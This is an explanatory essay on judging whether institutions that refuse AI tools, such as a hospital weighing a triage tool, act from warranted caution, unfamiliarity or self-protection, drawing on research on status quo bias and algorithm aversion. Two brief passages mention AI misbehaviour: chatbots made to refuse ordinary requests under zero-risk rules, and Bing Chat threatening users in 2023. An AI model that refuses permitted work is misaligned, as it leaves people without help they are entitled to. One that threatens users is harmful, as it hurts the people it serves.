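# Telling warranted caution from unfamiliarity when institutions resist AI

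## Warranted caution, unfamiliarity and self-protection

Hospitals, courts, lenders and public agencies can now buy tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) to do part of their work. Some are statistical models that estimate how likely a patient is to fall seriously ill, a defendant to reoffend or a borrower to default. Others generate text, such as draft letters or summaries of case files. Many institutions decline these tools or put off the decision for years. Some have examined the evidence and found it weak, while others have examined very little and prefer to go on as they are. Both may give safety as their reason, so telling them apart takes some work.

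That work falls to whoever has to judge the refusal, such as a member of the hospital's board, a health official, an auditor, or perhaps a patient group that wants the tool. They need to know whether the institution had good reason to refuse, given what it could have known at the time.

Institutions' reluctance to use AI has three main sources. *Warranted caution* is based on the evidence available at the time and on defensible standards for both the tool and current practice, and it would change if the evidence changed. *Unfamiliarity* makes institutions reluctant because a tool is new or strange, and evidence about the tool does little to change that. *Self-protective caution* serves the institution or the profession, for example by sparing it blame or lost income, whatever the effect on the public.

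A single refusal can combine warranted caution, unfamiliarity and self-protection. Suppose a hospital turns down a tool that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The head of intensive care points out that nobody has tested the tool on patients like hers. Several senior doctors dislike the idea of a computer telling them whom to examine. The hospital's lawyer fears that a family will sue over an alert that a nurse ignored. The committee's single vote covers all three objections.

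A good trial on the hospital's own patients supporting the tool would satisfy the head of intensive care. It would probably do little to persuade the senior doctors, and the lawyer might worry more, since an ignored alert from a proven tool is harder to explain in court. The refusal was warranted if the head of intensive care's objection would have been enough without the other two. Finding the lawyer's memo is therefore not enough to show that the hospital was wrong, but the hospital still has to show that its sound objection drove the decision.

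### Preferring the current option

Some apparent caution may be status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is the current one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire of decisions to make as an investor, a manager or an official. For each question, a student saw either a neutral version, in which every option was new, or a version that presented one option as the existing arrangement. In one question, students chose among four investments for money inherited from a great-uncle. In the neutral version, 32% chose municipal bonds. When the great-uncle had already left the money in municipal bonds, 47% kept them. When he had left it in something else, 21% moved it into municipal bonds. The question stated that switching cost next to nothing.

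The groups behind those percentages were small (19 students in one of them), so the pooled result matters more. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option's share of choices when it is the existing arrangement is 0.177 plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral version. An option that half of people would pick if everything were new gets about 59% when it is already in place. With four equally popular options, the one in place gets 38.5% instead of 25%. The students' choices were hypothetical and unpaid, but the effect has mostly held up. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four scenarios in two preregistered experiments with 627 American participants and found the effect in all but one, a choice of car colour.

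Another of the 1988 questions resembles the position of an institution facing a new tool. Students played the head of a consulting firm choosing between an older office and a newer, better placed one, with the new landlord paying all moving costs. Those who started in the older office would accept, on average, about 10% higher rent to move to the newer one. Those who started in the newer office wanted a rent cut of about 22% to move to the older one. Only the starting office differed between the groups. For an AI tool, the equivalent question is whether a hospital that already had the tool would pay to get rid of it.

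Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices, including the health insurance of some 9,000 Harvard employees. In 1980 about 62% of those enrolled had Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the established plan, and the university later added several competitors. By 1986, among staff aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were with Blue Cross/Blue Shield, compared with about 12% of recent arrivals choosing from the same list. Fewer than 4% of employees switched plans in an ordinary year. But when Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper version, 466 people moved to it from the old plan, and long-standing members took it up about as readily as newcomers did. Old customers would accept something new from a supplier they knew. An institution may do the same with an AI feature that arrives inside software it already uses, in which case familiarity leads it to accept the feature carelessly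 rather than reject it carelessly.

Staying with the status quo can be rational. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give as reasons the cost of switching, uncertainty about the alternative, and the effort of analysing the choice. Their questionnaire removed most of these reasons, so they could call the remaining preference for the status quo a bias. A real hospital has to train staff, connect the tool to its records and work out what to do when it fails, and an outsider who ignores this work will see status quo bias in reasonable decisions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also describe motives closer to self-protection. People regret a bad result more when it follows from something new they did than when it follows from inaction, and a decision maker may stick to an earlier choice because reversing it would suggest that the choice had been poor. In an organisation, the people with these motives are individuals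 who have their own reputations to protect.

### Losing confidence in a machine that errs

Resistance to AI may also come from algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularised the phrase in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies of what triggers the preference.

In the first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used real data on past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how each had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and the fourth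 did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's throughout. In the admissions task, they had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, participants who had watched the model at work were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model beat the human. They too were less likely to bet on the model, though in one of the four studies the difference was too small to rule out chance.

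People lost confidence in the model after watching it err in all four studies, but they lost confidence in a human after watching larger errors in only one. Before they saw any errors, they tended to have more confidence in the model than in the human. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result. People were put off by seeing the model make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than their own. Self-protection may also play a part. Participants bet on the model more often when the rival forecaster was a stranger than when it was themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom the algorithm threatens to replace, though this rests on a comparison between separate experiments.

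The finding helps in judging whether an institution was right to stop a trial after the tool made a bad mistake. The mistake is a reason to stop only if it is worse, or more frequent, than the mistakes staff make without the tool. If nobody counted the staff's mistakes, the institution could not make that comparison.

The research findings are mixed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced professionals relied on it less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. The finding about professionals matters most for institutions, because professionals advise hospitals and courts on whether to adopt AI. In a field study, *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined drivers for a large Asian ride-hailing platform whose AI recommended where to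 wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow advice that conflicted with their own experience of a place and time, and they tended to copy other drivers. But the platform had designed the advice to make the whole system efficient, so a driver who ignored it may have been sensibly protecting his own earnings.

### What the pooled studies show

In 2025, two teams published large meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Here, a negative value means that people favoured the human.

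*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues, pools 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each decision context on whether people would see AI as more capable than a human and whether the task seemed to call for personal treatment. People preferred AI where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (*d* = 0.27). In every other combination they preferred the human (*d* = −0.50). Detecting fraud falls in the first group. Therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis fall in the second, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Lu attributes the resistance there to people's wish to be seen as distinct from others. The team also found more appreciation of AI in countries with low unemployment, and Lu's explanation is that people who fear being replaced are slower to embrace it.

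Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion of −0.21. The effects varied widely, and *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis output for the same project, gives a plausible range of −1.20 to 0.78 for a new study. Aversion was stronger in law and public safety (−0.45) and social welfare (−0.40) than in health care (−0.19) or business operations (−0.12). It also shrank from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in studies from 2020 to 2023. In the more recent studies, it was effectively zero (0.02) for judgements of the AI's competence but still −0.19 for behaviour. People may have come to believe that AI is good at a task before they are willing to use it.

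Both teams count any preference for a human as aversion, even when the human really is better. The results from Zehnle and colleagues allow a partial separation, because participants in some studies were told how well the AI performed. There, *d* was −0.53 where the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 where the two were equal, and −0.11 where the AI was better, which is not distinguishable from zero. So people respond to evidence about performance, as warranted caution would require, but they keep some preference for the human at equal performance. Unfamiliarity could produce that remaining preference, but so could a wish for personal treatment, and 275 of the 440 effects come with no information on performance.

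The teams contradict each other on at least one point. In Qin and Lu's data, people were more favourable to physical robots than to disembodied algorithms. In Zehnle's, robots drew the most hostile reactions (−0.83), though only 13 effects concerned them. The results depend heavily on which studies a team includes, which is a reason for caution when citing this literature as evidence that a particular committee was biased.

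A larger limitation is that almost all of this evidence concerns individuals rather than institutions. About 95% of the effects in Zehnle's pool also come from outside field settings. A hospital decides through committees, budget holders and lawyers, on behalf of patients who have no vote. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives an example of how the interests of decision-makers and the people affected can diverge. A recruiter may think of screening CVs as an impersonal task that suits AI, while the applicants feel that nothing could be more personal. Even studies of officials at work examine them as individuals. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, officials often override algorithmic recommendations, and one study it covers found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when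 judges departed from the advice in sentencing. That is a reason to doubt that every override reflects superior knowledge of the case, but it doesn't explain why a court system would refuse to buy the software.

The experiments show that these mechanisms exist and roughly how strong they are in individuals. An auditor cannot determine from these experiments what proportion of institutional refusals come from bias, let alone whether a particular refusal does.

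### Good reasons and good outcomes

A refusal was warranted if the reasons and evidence available to the institution at the time supported it, and *borne out* if later events confirmed the prediction behind it. As the sepsis example shows, a warranted refusal may not be borne out, and an unwarranted one may be.

| | Later events confirm the worry | Later events do not confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted** | Nobody had tested the tool outside its maker's own data, and the hospital declined. A later test finds that it misses most cases. | Nobody had tested the tool outside its maker's own data, and the hospital declined. A later test finds that it works well. |
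| **Not warranted** | Good trials existed, and the hospital ignored them because staff disliked the idea. The tool later fails for a reason nobody had raised. | Good trials existed, and the hospital ignored them because staff disliked the idea. The tool goes on working elsewhere. |

The hospital in the top row reasoned equally well in both columns, and the hospital in the bottom row reasoned equally badly. People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition to 20 students. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated his physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the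 operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, though the physician had the same information in both cases.

Most students the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings showed the bias anyway. Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read about either a success or a death. The effect was large (*d* between 0.77 and 1.1), and it was still 0.64 among people who thought the outcome should make no difference.

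In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants read about people choosing between cash prizes and gambles, and learned what the rejected option would have paid. They rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. An institution that turns down an AI tool is in the same position once the tool fails elsewhere. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, and the first sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, both disappointed many observers, and every early refusal of them now looks shrewd. Some were, but others may have come from people who would have refused anything. A hospital's mistake in declining a useful tool gets less attention, because the patients it would have helped usually remain unknown.

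Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence in two ways. If the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of bad reasoning. The results of many similar decisions also provide information about the odds that a single result cannot. Someone judging a committee should therefore rely on its papers if they are available, and draw only tentative conclusions if only the result is known.

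Research on algorithm aversion can also mistake reasonable caution for aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment that compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, counted every rejection of correct algorithmic advice as algorithm aversion. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But participants had to decide before learning whether the advice was correct, so some of those rejections may have been reasonable given what they knew.

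### Reading accuracy figures

Judging whether an institution weighed the evidence properly requires understanding that evidence, which for tools that flag people comes mostly in four measures. For example, a sepsis tool might screen 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tool flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 40 of the 50 ill patients and misses 10. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the tool does not flag. At 90% specificity, it does not flag 855 of the 950 other patients and raises false alerts on 95.

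| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool raises an alert** | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| **Tool stays silent** | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so about seven alerts in ten are false even though the tool scores well on the other two measures. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 7%. A ward with a smaller share of ill patients than the maker's trial can therefore get a much higher share of false alerts, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

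The remaining measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Most such tools give each patient a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but produces more false alerts. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how many alerts a nurse will face on a shift or how many of them will be real.

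No one can make a decision from these figures without knowing what the staff would do with an alert. Baron and Hershey gave participants a similar case. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but raise a false alarm in 20% of healthy people. A positive result would raise her probability to only about 17%, so there is no reason to accept the cost and danger of the test. (With the sepsis tool's false alarm rate of 10%, a positive result would mean about 30%, and the test could change what they did.) On a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave doctors who ordered the X-ray average ratings of 11 when the woman turned out to have cancer and 17 when she did not. Doctors who declined it got −9 and −1, respectively.

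## Stating the objection and testing it against current practice

Suppose a hospital committee declines to adopt a triage tool, software that estimates how urgently each emergency patient needs care. The minutes record only that members "were not comfortable with AI making decisions about emergency patients at this stage". A committee could write that sentence out of warranted caution, unfamiliarity or self-protection. No study could confirm or refute the objection, because it contains no claim about what the tool would do.

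A reviewer should start by turning the refusal into five items: the tool and its version, the use, the people affected, the comparator (what staff would do without the tool) and the finding that would change the decision. The committee's papers will supply some of these, and its members may have to supply the rest. An hour of questions might produce this:

| Item | In the minutes | After questioning |
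|---|---|---|
| **Tool and version** | "AI" | Version 3 of one product, which estimates a patient's chance of needing critical treatment from age, vital signs and the nurse's notes |
| **Use** | "Making decisions" | Showing the nurse a suggested urgency level, which she can overrule |
| **People affected** | "Emergency patients" | Adults arriving at this department, about 20,000 every six months |
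| **Comparator** | Nothing | This department's nurses, on all shifts, using their present method |
| **Finding that would change the decision** | Nothing | Over six months of silent running, the tool's sensitivity is at least ten percentage points above the nurses' and its specificity is no lower |

Silent running means letting the tool produce outputs on live cases without anyone acting on them, so that staff can check them afterwards.

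The version matters because makers revise their products, and findings about one version may not hold for the next. Nurses' methods change too. More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a written procedure for sorting patients into five levels of urgency. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) measured that version's accuracy in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals from 2016 to 2020. Their results do not cover the fifth version, which came out in 2023.

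In the example, writing down how the tool would be used removes part of the objection. The committee had pictured software that sets the order of the queue, where an error might go unnoticed for hours, but the maker had offered a suggestion on the nurse's screen. Writing down who would be affected may split the decision in two, because a hospital could have good grounds to refuse the tool for children but not for adults. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of digital triage and found only two that tested models for predicting critical illness in children.

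When committees compare a triage tool with current practice, they tend to picture a good nurse on a quiet morning. Sax and colleagues found that nurses assigned one of the two most urgent levels to 65.9% of patients who later needed critical treatment (sensitivity) and a less urgent level to 83.4% of those who did not (specificity). Errors were more common outside office hours. Some of the "misses" were patients who got worse unexpectedly after triage, because the researchers judged nurses by the treatment patients later received. How often nurses underestimated urgency also differed threefold between hospitals. A hospital therefore needs its own figures, since a tool that would help an average department might make one of the best departments worse.

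The committee should express the finding that would change its decision as a number, and choose that number before it sees any results. Suppose that 600 of the 20,000 adults need critical treatment. If this hospital's nurses match the Californian average, they recognise about 395 of them and miss about 205. A tool with a sensitivity ten percentage points higher would recognise 60 more. With 600 patients, chance alone could move a measured sensitivity by about four points in either direction, so it would be unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.

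Some committees will answer that no finding would change their minds. If they had given safety as their reason, it was not the whole reason. But a refusal can also rest on a right, as when a court holds that a defendant is entitled to have a person decide the sentence, however accurate the software is. Evidence about accuracy doesn't bear on that objection, so the court should defend it as a principle and apply it consistently. A court that lets a fixed table settle most of its fines would have to explain why the principle doesn't cover fines.

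The reviewer should also note which answers the committee had when it made its decision and which it worked out later, because intelligent people, when questioned, can construct a strong objection that played no part in their decision.

### Equal evidence

In the equal-evidence test, the reviewer applies the institution's standard for the tool to current practice. Refusing the tool means continuing with current practice, which has its own errors. A missed heart attack does the patient the same harm whether a nurse or a program missed it. If current practice fails the standard, the institution has to drop the standard, enforce it on both, or explain why the two deserve different treatment.

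Suppose a doctor on the committee objects that the tool misses 24 of every 100 critically ill patients. That is a serious defect, but the nurses in the Californian study missed 34 of every 100. The doctor has compared the tool with a department that makes no mistakes, which is not an available option.

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz called this kind of reasoning the "nirvana" approach. Someone finds a gap between a real arrangement and an ideal one, and concludes that the real one is inefficient without asking whether any available arrangement would do better. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds the same fallacy in proposals for regulating AI, some of which measure AI against a world without risk. One example is a 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI, which sets a zero-risk standard by listing the kinds of content that services must not produce. Zhang argues that no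 service can meet this standard, and that providers will respond by making their chatbots refuse ordinary requests.

Demands for explanation often fail the equal-evidence test. Zhang cites work by John Zerilli and colleagues on a double standard in which some policies require a possibly unattainable degree of transparency from machines but only ordinary practical reasons from people. A triage nurse may write "looks unwell", and nobody asks her which facial features led her to say so. A committee that accepts her note could reasonably require the tool to show which vital signs raised its estimate, but it should not require a full account of the calculation. Zhang goes too far in claiming that people never demand full explanations of human decisions as they do of AI. Judges have to give reasons in many cases, and a higher court can overturn a decision whose reasons don't support it. A court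 that rejects software because it cannot give such reasons is applying the standard it already applies to judges.

The same check applies to the standard of proof. A committee might insist on a trial showing that the tool saves lives, even though it adopted its present triage method without one. Sax and colleagues cite a review in which more than three quarters of the studies of triage accuracy relied on experts' opinions of medical records or simulated cases.

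A tool's supporters can commit the nirvana fallacy too. Demsetz was criticising a reformer, the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in research and that government or another non-profit body should therefore finance it. Demsetz replied that the faults of private enterprise do not show that the alternative would do better. A salesperson who tells the hospital that its nurses miss a third of critically ill patients, but gives no evidence that the tool would do better, makes the same mistake. Zhang's own essay is open to a similar question. Zhang warns that governments lack the expertise to control AI and suggests that companies under market pressure will often make their systems safer on their own, but offers no measurements comparing the two.

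The published evidence on triage tools supports a narrower objection than the doctor's. In four of the studies that Ashour and colleagues reviewed, AI models predicted critical illness among adults better than conventional triage did, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.89 compared with 0.74 to 0.80. But an AUROC doesn't show how many patients a tool would miss at the threshold a hospital uses. Ashour and colleagues also found too little external validation and too few reports of calibration (whether, for example, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk become critically ill). They estimated that AI triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits, but these figures depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness. A 2025 review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found only six studies of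 such systems in practice.

The hospital could therefore object that nobody has measured this tool on patients like its own at the threshold the hospital would use. That objection passes the test because the hospital can measure its nurses the same way from its existing records.

Institutions sometimes have good reason to hold a tool to a higher standard than their staff. One reason is that a model repeats its errors at every site that uses it. A nurse who underrates chest pain in young women affects one department during her shifts, but if 21 hospitals buy a model with the same fault, all of them will make the mistake day and night, and a patient who gives up waiting at one hospital will get the same answer at the next. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a model could miss fewer patients than nurses do overall and still concentrate its misses on one group.

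But nurses' errors follow patterns too. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and patients, Sax and colleagues found that nurses were 18.5% more likely to underestimate the urgency of Black patients than of White patients, and about 30% more likely to do so for people taking insulin or sulfonylureas, another type of diabetes drug. When a model repeats an error everywhere, the error is also easier to find by pooling records, and the model's maker can correct it once for all 21 hospitals, provided that someone is looking and the maker responds. The problem of repetition therefore justifies asking for results by patient group and a way to withdraw the tool quickly, but not requiring the tool to be free of errors. In the example, the committee could add to its fifth item that the tool must do no worse than the nurses for any large group of patients.

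### Reversal

In the reversal test, the reviewer asks the institution to imagine that it already uses the tool and to say whether it would switch back. The idea comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which offers a way to detect status quo bias in arguments about human enhancement.

Bostrom and Ord give the example of a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence, which many people expect to do more harm than good. They ask those people whether lowering intelligence would do good, and expect most to say no. Anyone who gives both answers believes the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. If a quantity can take many values and only a few are local optima, it would be a coincidence for the present value to be one. The present value may still be one, but those who think so have to explain why. If they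 cannot, Bostrom and Ord suspect them of status quo bias.

This argument doesn't transfer directly to buying software. A hospital that hasn't bought a tool uses it for no patients, so it can't use it for fewer. And when there are only two options, it wouldn't be much of a coincidence if the current one were better.

The original test still works if the reviewer can find a quantity that could either increase or decrease. Triage already combines written rules with a nurse's judgement, and the tool would shift the balance towards rules. The reviewer can therefore ask whether the hospital would do better with fewer rules, by scrapping the Emergency Severity Index and letting nurses rank patients as they see fit. If the committee rejects both more rules and fewer, it should explain why the current mix is best. It might answer that a nurse can check the index's short list of questions in her head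 but cannot check a statistical model.

Bostrom and Ord's *double* reversal test is closer to an institution's position. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists offer a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems right to accept. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Almost nobody would think they should add poison to the water to prevent this. Leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to people who had never faced the poison. Anyone who accepts both judgements therefore has a strong reason to favour the therapy even without the poison.

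The hospital's version might begin with a shortage of experienced nurses that would make triage less accurate. The hospital brings in the tool to keep accuracy where it was, and two years later it has recruited enough nurses again. If it would then keep the tool, and so have better triage than before the shortage, it needs a reason for refusing the same improvement now.

The simpler question of whether the institution would switch back keeps the end of this story but omits the shortage. It also replaces a quantity with a choice between two options, so the argument about local optima no longer applies. Failing the adapted test is therefore weaker evidence of bias than failing the original.

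Californian electricity customers, like the Harvard employees with their health plans, tended to keep what they had. In a 1991 survey that Bostrom and Ord cite, about 60% of customers with a very reliable supply and 58% of those with a cheaper, less reliable one chose to keep their current service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose the other's service, though the two groups may have had different needs.

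The reviewer should ask the committee, "Suppose version 3 were already running here, and you knew no more about its accuracy than you know today. Would you remove it?" If the committee would remove the tool, its objection is to the tool itself and doesn't depend on whether the tool is already in use. If it would keep the tool, it has to explain why it refuses to install it. The question shouldn't begin "Suppose you had used this tool for five years", because that implies five years without disaster, which would be evidence in the tool's favour.

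Switching costs often explain why a hospital without an AI tool doesn't install it and a hospital with the tool doesn't remove it. Suppose that installing the tool and training staff costs $300,000, that removing it costs another $300,000, and that each hospital plans for five years. A hospital without the tool should install it only if it expects the tool to be worth more than $60,000 a year, counting the value of better care. A hospital that has the tool should remove it only if it does more than $60,000 of net harm a year. If the true figure lies between those limits, both hospitals are right to stay as they are. But a committee that puts the benefit at $200,000 a year cannot cite the switching cost as its reason for rejecting the tool.

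Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate the costs of switching, since those costs occur once and the benefit is permanent. Software fits that argument less well, because contracts expire and each new version may need new training and new checks. Years of relying on the tool might also leave nurses out of practice at triage without it. Because going back would be hard later, a committee could sensibly refuse now to preserve option value, the worth of keeping a choice open.

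To separate transition costs from preference, the reviewer can use a thought experiment from Nebel (2015), *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. A genie offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right with no transition costs. The signs change overnight, and drivers wake up remembering the new rule. Many people would then see no reason to prefer the left. The committee can ask itself whether it would accept the triage tool from such a genie. If it would, its objection is to the transition costs, and a cheaper installation or a smaller trial might meet it.

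Bostrom and Ord point out that an untried change may turn out better than expected as well as worse, so uncertainty favours the current arrangement only when the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. The status quo sometimes passes the test, as in their example of a proposal to make everyone four inches taller, which would require new clothes, vehicles and buildings and bring no obvious benefit.

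Bostrom and Ord apply the test only to claims about consequences, so it cannot settle whether a defendant has a right to a human judge. They also concede that it is less conclusive for very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked a way of meeting the burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that the emotional leanings behind status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. Nebel accepts the test as a fallible guide to bias, since it can give both false positives and false negatives.

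**Functions that nobody wrote down.** A committee may say that it can't list everything the present arrangement does and would rather not find out by removing it. The classic statement of this worry is in the English writer G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*, in a passage reprinted in the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*. A reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and to come back when he can say what it is for. Chesterton reasons that somebody put up the fence on purpose, so a person who sees no purpose in it has probably missed something.

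In the few minutes a triage nurse spends with a patient, she may do several things that no triage score records, such as noticing that a woman falls silent when her partner answers for her, moving a coughing patient away from the others, or calming someone who was about to walk out. If the tool shortened the conversation, the department might lose all of this while its measured accuracy improved.

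Chesterton's argument requires people to find out what the fence is for, and it no longer applies once they have. In the longer passage quoted in *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022), he allows that a reformer who knows the original purposes may judge that they were bad, have become bad or are no longer served by the fence. The hospital could watch its triage desk for a week and list what nurses do there besides assigning a level. It could then decide which of those jobs to protect, perhaps by keeping the conversation at its present length. Chesterton expects the reformer to do the inquiry, but in a hospital the staff know most about what the triage desk does. If they cite hidden functions and will not help anyone look for them, the reviewer should give the objection little weight.

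In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is of value even when something of greater value could replace it. Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job, in which God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. On Cohen's view, works of art, institutions and traditions similarly matter as the particular things they are, and a person who would trade them for any slightly better substitute has failed to value them properly.

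Nebel argues that Cohen's principle partly defends people who fail the reversal test, because on this view losing an existing good is worse than failing to gain an equal one. The defense is only partial because the reasons for change may be stronger. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book, expresses the idea as an inequality. Replacement is justified only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* is the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) is the additional value that *x* has as the particular thing it is. Bader also raises the difficulty that the replacement, once it exists, acquires an additional value of its own, so people who ought to have regretted the change in advance may have reason to welcome it afterwards. For the same reason, if one hospital had the tool and another did not, both could follow Cohen's principle and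 rightly keep what they had.

An institution that uses this defence has to name the thing it wants to keep. A jury, or a village practice where the doctor has known three generations of a family, is a plausible candidate, but a triage form is not, because its value lies in sorting patients well and a form that sorts them better can replace it without loss. The institution should also state what it would give up by keeping the thing it names. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because it sacrifices value to keep valuable things. In the imagined hospital, keeping unaided triage might mean that nurses recognise 60 fewer critically ill patients in time every six months.

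Existing practice also includes things nobody should cherish, such as the higher rate at which nurses underestimated Black patients' needs, and Cohen's principle gives no reason to keep those. When a profession says it is protecting a tradition, the reviewer should find out whether the people it serves value the tradition too. If only the profession does, its caution is more likely to be self-protective.

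### Responsiveness

For the responsiveness test, the reviewer checks whether the objection changed when the evidence did. People who refuse because something is unknown should reconsider when it becomes known. The reviewer needs a dated list of the evidence and, next to it, what the institution gave as its objection at each point. Here are two imagined hospitals considering the same triage tool:

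| | New evidence | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | The maker publishes its own accuracy figures | "Nobody independent has tested it." | "Nobody independent has tested it." |
| **Year 2** | University researchers report good results at three other hospitals | "Our patients are older. We will run it silently here." | "A computer can't see how ill someone looks." |
| **Year 3** | Hospital A's silent run shows good accuracy, except for patients who speak no English | "We will use it for English speakers and keep testing it for the others." | "Staff need more time to get used to the idea." |

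In the first year, nobody could have told the hospitals apart. By the third, Hospital A had narrowed its objection to the patients for whom the evidence was still poor. Hospital B had given three objections, and the last two were unrelated to the studies published in the meantime. Hospital A also changed its objection, so a change is not suspicious in itself. The reviewer should check whether each new objection responds to what the latest evidence showed or left open.

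Nebel proposes a similar check on preferences. If people would stop preferring an option once they learned it was not the status quo, they probably preferred it because they thought it was. The same check applies to Hospital B's second objection. If the hospital already had the tool, would anyone propose removing it because a computer can't see how ill someone looks?

New evidence should move an institution only as far as the quality of that evidence warrants. The hospital that asked for sensitivity at its own threshold could read all four AUROC comparisons that Ashour and colleagues collected and keep its objection, because none reports that figure. Sometimes the maker has the evidence but will not release it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some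 users in 2023. An institution that keeps refusing because a maker withholds its test results is still responding to the evidence it has.

A clean record may also justify less confidence than it seems to if the harm in question is rare. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on the tenth. Even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, a run of nine successes would still happen about one time in twenty. A committee that is unimpressed by a few months without a serious incident may be reasoning the same way.

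Institutions that ask for more evidence and do nothing to get it are harder to judge. Casper and colleagues show that such requests can easily become a means of delay. They print three unattributed statements that the evidence was too weak to justify action. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing an AI safety bill in California. The wording gives little clue to which is which. They also describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry facing regulation funds doubtful science and insists that nobody knows enough to act. They fear that calls for evidence can delay AI regulation in the same way.

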